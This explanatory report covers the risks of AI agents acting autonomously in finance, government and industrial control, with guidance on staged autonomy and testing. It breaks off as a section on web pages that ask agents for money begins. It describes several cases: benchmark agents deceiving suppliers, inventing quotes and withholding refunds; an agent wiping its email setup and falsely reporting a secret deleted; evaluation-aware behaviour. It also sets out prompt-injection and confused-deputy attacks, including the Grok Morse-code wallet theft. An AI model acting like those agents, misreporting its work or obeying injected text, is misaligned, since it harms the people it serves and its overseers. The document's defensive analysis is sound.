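# AI agents acting with little human oversight in finance, government and infrastructure: the risks, and how to act cautiously under uncertainty

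## What AI agents are now allowed to do with money, public decisions and equipment

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out with software tools over several steps. An agent told to pay this month's suppliers opens the mailbox, looks up the orders and sends the money, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices. Some public bodies use them in their offices, and operators of power systems, water systems and factories have begun to use them around industrial equipment. Much of the information these agents act on is incomplete, and some of it comes from strangers.

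Automation in finance is much older than agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides its history into three generations. Programs first automated rules, such as how to split a large order into small ones. Machine learning then automated predictions, such as credit scores, while people decided what to do with them. Agents automate the workflow by gathering information, interpreting it, checking it against constraints and, in some settings, acting. *The Mills Review*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the same change as a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

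### How an agent works

The AI company Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), defines an agent as an AI that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats this loop until it has finished the task or needs to check with a person.

In most current agents, the model is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text. At each turn, the surrounding software gives the model a block of text called the context, which contains the company's standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the task so far. If the model's reply names a tool and supplies the details (for example, to look up purchase order 4471), the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for the tools and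 the code that connects them to the model. Designers can set a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, to start the loop with nobody present, and some agents create sub-agents to do parts of the job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes both features.

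To make a payment, the model can only write a request, which ordinary software then carries out or refuses. A company can therefore impose a hard limit, which is a restriction that software or equipment outside the model enforces and that the model cannot change. If the banking software caps payments at £5,000, it will refuse a larger one however convincing the invoice is. An instruction asking the agent not to exceed £5,000 is weaker, because a convincing invoice could lead the model to disregard it.

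The model also receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email in the same form, and there is no guarantee that it will follow the instructions and treat the email only as information. This is why untrusted input matters, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its authorised users could have written or altered.

### One invoice, from email to payment

A hypothetical company's payments agent handles 2,000 invoices a day, averaging £600 each. Each invoice goes through about six steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

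1. **The email arrives and triggers the agent.** Anyone can write to an accounts mailbox. The invoice may be a forgery or a duplicate, or it may carry a prompt injection, text that someone has placed in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction.
2. **A tool turns the attachment into text**, and the model picks out the supplier, the amount and the account number. A bad scan can make £1,600 into £7,600.
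3. **The agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery record.** The warehouse may not have logged the delivery yet. Two orders from one supplier may look alike.
4. **It compares the bank details with those on file.** If they differ, the supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have written the email. If they agree, the file may still be wrong, because someone altered it last week.
5. **The model chooses to pay, to hold, or to escalate**, which means stopping before the action and passing the decision to a person. It can misread its instructions here, or overrate its own certainty. Asking it to state a confidence helps only if the model has good calibration: of the invoices it marks as 95% certain, about 95% should turn out to be right.
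6. **The agent calls the payment tool and reads the reply.** If the connection drops, the money may or may not have gone, and an agent that simply tries again can pay twice.

A better model would misread fewer scans, but it would still have no record of a delivery that nobody has logged, and it could not repair a supplier file that a fraudster has already edited.

An agent's access matters as much as its errors. ASD's ACSC describes an invented case close to this one, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits all of its access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the name of a trusted agent. The agencies' main answer is least privilege, which means giving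 an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. For example, an agent that matches invoices needs to read the supplier file but not edit it.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deception

The company can be uncertain about an invoice because of chance, because it lacks a fact, or because someone is lying to it. Distinguishing these causes matters because a sensible response to one can be useless or harmful against another.

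Chance is the uncertainty that remains however much anyone knows. When a company pays a deposit, the supplier may go bankrupt before it delivers. The company can't rule this out by reading more emails, so it can only estimate the odds and keep the deposit small. AI models add to the chance because engineers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) points out in joint guidance on AI in industrial systems. An agent may therefore approve an invoice on Monday and hold an identical one on Tuesday.

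When an agent is missing knowledge, somebody else has it. For example, the warehouse manager knows whether the pallets arrived. The agent can ask or wait for the record to be updated, and the only downside is delay.

Deception is different because an opponent selects the evidence. Gathering more of it can make things worse. If an agent replies to a suspicious email to ask whether the new bank details are correct, the fraudster will say yes. The agent has to check using a phone number or address that the company already held. Past error rates also mislead, because fraudsters adapt. If one in fifty bank account changes was fraudulent last year, that rate reflects how fraudsters behaved then. A fraudster who discovers that the agent pays anything under £1,000 without a check will start sending invoices for £990.

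A new account number looks the same on the page whether the supplier changed banks, a clerk mistyped it or a thief wrote it.

### Why acting differs from advising

Gong separates an agent's recommendation from the action that reaches the market, and writes the action as a function of the recommendation: *q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*). Here *D* is the recommendation, *q* the executed action, *A* the agent's depth of autonomy, *S* the supervisors' capacity to see and control it, and Λ all the approval rules, limits and checks in between. Two agents can make the same bad recommendation and do very different amounts of damage. When software only advises, Λ includes a person who reviews every case before anything happens.

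Without that person, an agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them. Over an eight-hour day, the invented company's agent pays an invoice about every 14 seconds, for a total of £1.2 million. If a fault begins at nine o'clock and an accountant notices at eleven, the agent has paid 500 invoices worth £300,000. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agents bring new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

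Errors also compound over the steps. Suppose each of the six steps goes right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. All six then go right about 94.1% of the time (0.99⁶), which leaves about 117 faulty invoices a day, worth about £70,000. At 99.9% per step, the figure falls to 12 invoices, worth about £7,200. This estimate is rough. Many faults cost nothing, and because the agent sees the result of each step, it can sometimes catch its own mistakes. But errors also cluster, and one corrupted supplier record spoils every invoice that depends on it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Models have improved since, but firms tend to respond by handing over longer tasks, so the error per task may not fall as fast as the error per step. The Bank of England noted in its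 November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that agents had grown more sophisticated and that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control them, singly and in groups.

Finally, a person can ignore bad advice, but some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo their effects once the error is discovered. A transfer to a thief who has since emptied the account is an example. Such actions may be rare overall. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic study, 0.8% of the tool calls made through the company's public interface were irreversible, and 73% had a human in the loop. But about half of that activity was software engineering, where a single command can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The payments agent makes perhaps six tool calls per invoice, one of which transfers money and may be irreversible.

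How much harm an agent's error can do depends heavily on the setting. Bengio and colleagues, writing about loss of control over AI systems, point to the criticality of the systems an AI touches, its access (the channels through which it can affect anything) and its permissions (what it may do without asking). The same factors matter for ordinary mistakes, and the organisation that deploys the agent chooses all of them.

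### How much autonomy firms grant

The most detailed recent figures come from British finance. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. The table shows the four degrees of autonomy and what each would mean for the payments agent.

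| Degree of autonomy | What the agent may do | The payments agent at this degree | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend; people decide | Lists invoices that look ready to pay, and a clerk pays them | 80% |
| Action within predefined rules | Execute actions inside fixed restrictions | Pays known suppliers when the invoice matches the order and is under £1,000 | 46% |
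| Conditional autonomy | Act, but obtain human approval for certain actions | Works through the whole mailbox and asks before paying a new supplier | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | Chooses whom to pay and when, and staff read a report afterwards | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several types of agent. The 2% row represents about two of the 105 firms, so a few different answers would have changed it a great deal. Each firm counts equally, whether it runs one agent or a thousand. The firms reported on themselves, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

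Productivity and coding agents were the most common. Some 16% of firms used agents to send customers automated messages, or 34% including planned deployments. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure was no more than 9%, even including plans for the coming year. So nearly half of these firms let agents act, but seldom on money. Few have or plan a payments agent like the one in the example, though the survey doesn't cover ordinary companies, which also pay suppliers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous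 financial AI* (2026).

Other surveys have produced very different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reported. Part of the gap may come from who answered, but most of it probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that pays matched invoices under £1,000 has autonomy in the everyday sense, but the British regulators would put it two rows above "broad". A figure for autonomous agents is of little use without knowing what the agents may do without a person's approval.

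Among firms in the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. This concentration makes correlated failure more likely, in which many agents make the same error at the same time because they share models, data or inputs.

In the public sector, the Bank of England has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

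### Where AI sits in industrial control

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power supply, water supply and manufacturing. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which sorts a site's devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners place AI in the model as follows.

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
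|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves | Supplies the data that models learn from |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or line | Some run small predictive models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control systems for one process | Predictive models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
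| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that record and manage production across a site | Predictive models estimate maintenance needs and support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | LLMs and agents improve workflows and analyse data, some of it from the OT network |

LLMs are thus mostly at the top levels, well away from the valves. At lower levels, the AI is typically a predictive model, which estimates a quantity or flags an odd reading but does not plan or choose among tools. An agent in the business network can still affect a pump through people's decisions, without any software command passing between levels. For example, it might read exported vibration data and recommend delaying the pump's maintenance by a month. If a manager agrees, the bearing could fail.

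Stopping an agent can also be more dangerous when it controls equipment. Every agent needs a fallback state, the condition the system moves to when the agent stops or someone overrules it. For the payments agent, that is a queue of unpaid invoices, which results in some late fees and annoyed suppliers. For a cooling pump, "off" may be the most dangerous setting, so engineers have to work out the safe condition for each process before they connect an agent to it.

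ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. The agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If their description of current use is right, some operators are already going beyond that recommendation.

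## Deciding which tasks to hand over, and on what evidence

It is hard to classify a whole job as low-risk because its tasks can vary so much. Accounts payable, for example, includes both filing receipts and wiring £80,000 to an unfamiliar company. An organisation will do better to sort the individual actions an agent could take. For each one, it should ask how much it could lose, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether anyone would notice an error before it caused damage.

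ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies similarly recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the least reliable of the three, because nobody knows a new agent's error rate and an attacker can change it. It therefore makes sense to sort actions by potential loss first and consider likelihood afterwards.

### Sorting the actions

The list of actions should start with what the agent's access allows it to do, since its instructions cover only what the company wants it to do. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent write access to all its files so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

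This also happens without malice. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that an outsider asked to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some back and forth, and with the outsider's approval, it wiped its own email setup instead. Its access to the machine allowed this, though nobody would have included it in the agent's job description.

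Combinations of permissions need their own entries. An agent that can both edit the supplier file and make payments can redirect a supplier's money, which neither permission allows alone. Repetition also matters. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that one transfer of $4,800 is normal, while five in a row to the same destination look like an attempt to stay under a reporting threshold.

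With that in mind, the procedure is:

1. List every action that the agent's tools and passwords permit, alone and in combination.
2. Estimate the largest loss from each, assuming that an attacker picks the details and that the error repeats until someone stops it.
3. Find out who could undo the action, and how long they would have.
4. Work out how an error would come to light, and compare that delay with the time available for undoing it.
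5. Let the agent act alone if whoever bears the largest loss can absorb it. If they can't, but errors would surface while someone can still reverse them, let it act under monitoring that the organisation has tested. Otherwise, give the decision to a person, or add a hard limit and return to step 2.

Here is how four actions come out.

| Action | Largest loss | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? | Result |
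|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a £40 purchase | £40 once, but thousands of pounds if a trick spreads among customers | Partly; chasing customers costs more than £40 | Yes, if staff compare refunds with returned goods every evening | The agent acts alone, with a limit on each refund and on the day's total |
| Pay a supplier | Whatever the bank will let through | Not once a thief has emptied the account | Often not; the real supplier may complain a month later | The agent pays known suppliers with unchanged bank details; a person confirms the rest |
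| Refuse a benefit claim | A family's rent and food, and perhaps its home | Back pay restores the money but not the home | Perhaps never; some people who have a good case don't appeal | The agent gathers documents; a person decides on refusals |
| Change a valve setting | Injury or destroyed equipment | No | The process may react within seconds | The agent recommends; separate equipment enforces safe limits |

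Wrongly refusing a benefit claim would look cheap in the agency's accounts because it saves the agency money, but the claimant bears the loss and may be unable to absorb even one month of it. Wrongful approvals are easier to find, since an auditor can sample the claims the agency is paying. An agency might therefore reasonably let an agent approve clear cases but not refuse any claims.

Engineers have methods for working out safe limits for the valve, and the international guidance on industrial control builds on them. For payments and refunds, spending caps are the main way to reduce the largest possible loss.

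Some actions on the list won't need an agent. The agencies advise organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If an invoice matches an order exactly, a short conventional program can approve it, and that program can't be manipulated by the text of an email.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Two hypothetical versions of the payments agent each process 2,000 invoices a day. Version A mishandles 1% of them, always by holding a good invoice for a day, which costs £5 in late fees and apologies. Version B mishandles only 0.01%, but each time it sends £50,000 to a thief. A makes 20 errors a day, costing £100 in total. B is 99.99% accurate and makes only one error every five days, but its errors cost an average of £10,000 a day.

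Volume is the other problem. If each action fails with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent makes 60,000 payments a month and fails on 1 in 20,000, the company should expect about three failures a month, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Even 99.995% accuracy is too low if the company can't tolerate a single failure.

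Some losses are also too large to judge by expected value. Suppose the agent saves £2 per invoice, or £120,000 a month, and each month carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £50 million loss that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is £50,000 a month, which leaves an expected net saving of £70,000. But over ten years, the chance of bankruptcy is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%.

The £70,000 is a correct average across a thousand such companies. In a typical month, one of them fails and the others keep their savings. But a single company can't use the others' savings to cover its losses, and once bankrupt it has no later months in which to earn the money back. Many small gains therefore don't compensate for a small chance of ruin if the company keeps taking that chance.

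An agent should be compared with the clerks it replaces, since no payment system is perfect and clerks can bankrupt a company too. But a clerk is unlikely to send £50 million to the wrong place without a colleague's signature. It is usually easier to make such a payment impossible for an agent than to show that its probability has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

### What a clean test record can establish

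Suppose the company checks *n* payments and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound: at any higher failure rate, the company would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

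The company therefore needs 60,000 payments without a failure, or a month's work, to show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million payments and more than four years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 95,000 payments to show the same 1 in 20,000.

A payment counts as clean only when someone has confirmed that the right supplier got the right amount. If a misdirected payment takes six weeks to discover, the company has to wait six weeks after the last payment before counting the clean ones. It also can't rely on the agent's report. In the secret email case described by Shapira and colleagues, the agent said the secret was gone while the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

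The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. Suppose one invoice in 200 has new bank details, as a thief's invoice would. The 60,000 clean payments then include 300 such invoices, and for those the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Even after a perfect month, the company can't rule out that the agent gets one in a hundred of these invoices wrong.

Several things break the inference altogether.

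**Attackers can deliberately trigger flaws that are rare in ordinary use.** A flaw might affect only one ordinary invoice in ten million, too few for any realistic test to find, but affect every invoice from a fraudster who has discovered the wording that triggers it.

An agent's working conditions can change after testing, for example when the company buys a subsidiary with different paperwork or starts giving the agent longer jobs. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%, typically starting to decline after 73 interactions. A test that stopped after 20 interactions would have missed the decline. A long job can also fill up the model's context, and the surrounding software then summarises earlier material to make room. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that the summary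 may silently omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

**The model changes.** Strictly speaking, a new version starts again with *n* = 0. The old version's record is still some evidence, because successive versions tend to resemble each other, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls this a major challenge to safety testing in practice. If an agent can distinguish test invoices from real ones, handling 60,000 test invoices correctly shows only how it behaves when tested. Checking a random sample of the agent's real work helps, as long as nothing in the agent's context reveals which items staff will check.

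Published safety scores are no substitute for a company's own testing. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly. The result was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. The benchmarks covered three different risks (misuse by the user, prompt injection and pursuing a goal by improper means), and a model may well be good at resisting one and bad at another, so a company can't take a high score on one benchmark as evidence of general safety.

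### What happened when agents ran businesses

Several recent experiments gave agents a business to run or real access to accounts, and watched for longer than an ordinary test would.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In a second phase, Anthropic used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, showed the agent each item's purchase cost, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic says requiring the agent to follow such procedures was among the changes that helped most.

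Adding a second agent as chief executive worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. This is a reason to be sceptical of any safeguard in which one copy of a model approves another's work.

The improvement was mostly in honest dealings. One employee nearly got the pair to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a vote had gone a certain way, and the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive. Futurism reported that when the Wall Street Journal's newsroom took over a version of the shop with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several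 bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. In Anthropic's offices, a person had to check every purchase because the agent couldn't pay for anything itself. These models are old now, but a payments agent also handles honest suppliers better than dishonest ones.

Simulations let researchers repeat the experiment. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs, including models that made money in most runs. The failures didn't coincide with the model's context filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

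*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, starts each model with $500, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Each average comes from five runs, which is enough to compare earnings, but even five smooth runs would only rule out a breakdown rate above about 45%.

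The balances also don't show how the models earned the money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version of the test. It also made up competitors' quotes and broke 11 agreements with rivals. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428, the second-best result so far, and kept goods it had not paid for. When the score is the bank balance, a model can improve it by ignoring refund requests. A company that judges its payments agent by the share of invoices paid on time has the same problem, because the easiest way for the agent to raise that share is to stop holding doubtful invoices.

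In the September results, Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,900 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Results varied enough between runs that the true difference may be smaller, but a customer could not have assumed that the newer model would do the same job better.

In the most recent experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to invent businesses and run them for profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with no human help and with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

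Few human founders turn a profit in 77 hours, so this is weak evidence about ability. The experiment's design is more useful. Andon Labs gave current models real bank accounts with nobody approving their decisions, and it could do so because it had put up only $15,000 in total. The small starting balance didn't limit its exposure to any legal trouble the agents might cause.

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access to their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study reports eleven cases of failure. In one, a stranger who said the matter was urgent got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked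 for it directly, but disclosed it and a bank account number when the same person asked for the whole email.

The study was not designed to measure how often such things happen. The researchers picked cases that illustrate different failures, and they also described several attacks that the agents resisted. The software was also at an early stage. For step 1 of the sorting procedure, however, one example is enough to put "sends the mailbox to a stranger" on the list for any agent that can read and send email.

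### Should a good record earn an agent more autonomy?

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five other agencies issued guidance recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that the results of current evaluations can change with minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

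The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states in its principle on human oversight that people should make decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Operators can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues argue that people cannot approve every step as agents take on longer chains of actions, and that reviewers who face too many requests stop reading them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) similarly argues that the goal in financial markets should be to expand the set of actions that firms can safely delegate, not to increase autonomy for its own sake.

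The two camps agree on more than their headlines suggest. The six agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. The camps mainly disagree about whether that access and independence should have an upper limit. Their positions may also reflect their incentives and sources. Cyber security agencies are held responsible for breaches but don't bear the consequences of slow casework, while the Consensus gets much of its material on agents from companies that sell them.

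The arithmetic of testing suggests that each side is right about different actions. The payments agent handles tens of thousands of small, matched invoices a month, so a month or two of checked work can justify a wider role, and if that judgment proves wrong, the company loses a few thousand pounds. Having a clerk check every such invoice forever would achieve little. But if the company makes only 20 payments a year above £1 million, even ten years without an error would only put the failure rate below about 1.5%, which is alarming for payments of that size, and the model would have changed many times in that period. No record will be long enough for rare actions with very large losses, so the agencies' ceiling makes sense for them unless a hard limit can reduce the loss.

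### Widening in stages, and the triggers for going back

The table below shows how the stages might look for the payments agent, assuming that 1,200 invoices a day come from known suppliers, match their orders and are under £1,000, and that another 200 a day are between £1,000 and £5,000.

| Stage | What the agent does | Clean record before the next stage | What that record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
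| 1. Shadow | Recommends; clerks decide and pay | 60,000 checked recommendations (one month) | Failure rate below 1 in 20,000 |
| 2. Small payments | Pays the invoices under £1,000 | 72,000 payments (two months) | Below 1 in 24,000 |
| 3. Medium payments | Also pays those up to £5,000 | 12,000 medium payments (two months) | Below 1 in 4,000 for this group |
| No further stage | A person confirms new suppliers, changed bank details and anything larger | None would be enough | |

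The last bound is much weaker than the others, but the company can accept it because the amounts are capped. At a failure rate of 1 in 4,000, the agent would misdirect at most about 1.5 medium payments a month, for a loss of up to £7,500. The company should decide what monthly loss it can bear and work out from that the record it needs, rather than choose a failure rate because it sounds impressive. The estimate assumes that errors come one at a time, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

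Rolling back should take less evidence than moving forward. Reasonable triggers include:

- a payment to the wrong account, however small;
- a new version of the model, a new tool or a change to the agent's instructions;
- a change in the work, such as a new subsidiary or currency;
- a fraud attempt that got past any of the checks, even if a later check caught it;
- a period when the monitoring was down, since nobody could have seen a failure.

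After a model update, the company can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps making payments. This requires a supplier that announces changes and keeps the old version available. The Singapore Consensus recommends that model developers signal material changes so that organisations can verify an agent's identity and credentials again. It also recommends that monitoring for drift run independently of the agent.

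Drift is harder to spot than an update. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing the agent's recent behaviour with a reference period using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the recent share of each kind of action and *Q* the earlier share. The result is zero if the shares haven't changed. Suppose the agent used to pay 90% of invoices, hold 8% and escalate 2%, and now pays 97%, holds 2.5% and escalates 0.5%. The divergence is about 0.037. Over 2,000 independent invoices, chance would produce a figure that large less than one time in a million. Somebody then has to check whether the agent has become careless or the invoices have become cleaner, because either could produce this result.

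In Marín and Chaudhary's design, the automatic controls can only tighten the agent's limits or stop it entirely, so an attacker who learns how the controls work can't use them to loosen those limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services scheme that similarly reduces an agent's autonomy when it detects a security event. The drawback is that restrictions triggered by false alarms accumulate. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which strict thresholds block more actions, the blocks count as anomalies, and the anomalies are used to justify the strict thresholds. They have not yet tested their framework empirically, so its false-alarm rate in practice is unknown. People will have to review the restrictions regularly and decide which to lift.

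A rollback also requires enough staff to take over the work. Moving the agent from stage 3 back to stage 1 gives the clerks 1,400 more invoices a day to handle. If the company has let most of its clerks go, its managers will be under heavy pressure to leave the agent at stage 3.

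## Protecting an agent from inputs an attacker can write

An agent's clean record on ordinary invoices is weak evidence that it will correctly handle an invoice a thief wrote to fool it. The most direct way to fool it is prompt injection. It has no known complete cure, so a company has to design its agent assuming that some attacks will get through to the model.

### Why prompt injection works

An LLM reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), so a company's instructions and a stranger's invoice reach it in the same form. Software can put markers around each part, and developers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the weighting is a tendency the model learned from examples, which no software enforces. If a sentence in the invoice looks enough like something the company would write, the model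 may act on it.

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but LLMs have no separate channel for data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. They compare the problem to one in image recognition, where researchers have worked for over a decade on inputs that make a model misread a picture and still haven't solved it.

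A person looking at the same document may not notice the text, because attackers can put it in a tiny white font, beyond the edge of a web page or in a file's metadata. Attackers also don't need to know much about their victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it.

### The confused deputy

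A thief who can't log in to a company's bank account may still be able to steal from it through an agent that can. Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when someone without access manipulates it into using its own legitimate access on their behalf.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies apply the term to their procurement scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and ends up approving payments. The attacker sends the procurement agent carefully crafted requests for actions an ordinary user couldn't take. Over time, other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's output, so they accept it without checking. A finance system that receives the resulting payment checks whether the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, which it is. The system won't check whose request led to the payment unless someone has designed it to.

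Checking permissions only once can make this worse. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the result. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can reach account-management functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request would have given the system a chance to refuse.

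### The Grok-linked wallet

In May 2026, an attacker used a confused deputy to take money. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading agent that also works through X, automatically creates a wallet for every account it deals with, including Grok's. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) reports that xAI held no administrator keys to Grok's wallet, so anyone who could influence Grok's posts effectively controlled the wallet.

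The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token. Bankr let wallets holding this token bypass its standard transfer limits. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message, which was an order to send 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker's address. Grok posted an accurate translation. Bankr's bot treated the post as a valid command and made the transfer, and the attacker immediately sold the coins.

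Rivera Campos values the coins at $150,000 to $174,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money reportedly came back, but only after DRB's community identified the attacker. On Rivera Campos's figures, that leaves roughly $30,000 to $35,000 missing. A company that can't identify the thief should expect to recover much less.

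Grok arguably did nothing wrong, since translating Morse code is a harmless request. The fault was that Bankr let a stranger raise the wallet's limits by sending it a gift, and treated any suitable text from Grok as the owner's order. If Bankr had required separate confirmation from an owner, the translation would have had no effect, and ignoring the gift would have kept the standard limits in place, which might have reduced the loss. On the blog of Giskard, Rivera Campos also recommends distrusting any text that has been translated or decoded. Giskard sells tests for such attacks, but the case supports the advice well, because a filter looking for suspicious English could easily miss the Morse code, and Bankr accepted the English version because it came from Grok.

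### Web pages that ask agents for money

*Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 6 July 2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. Both used fake websites, and they manipulated search results to lead agents to those sites.

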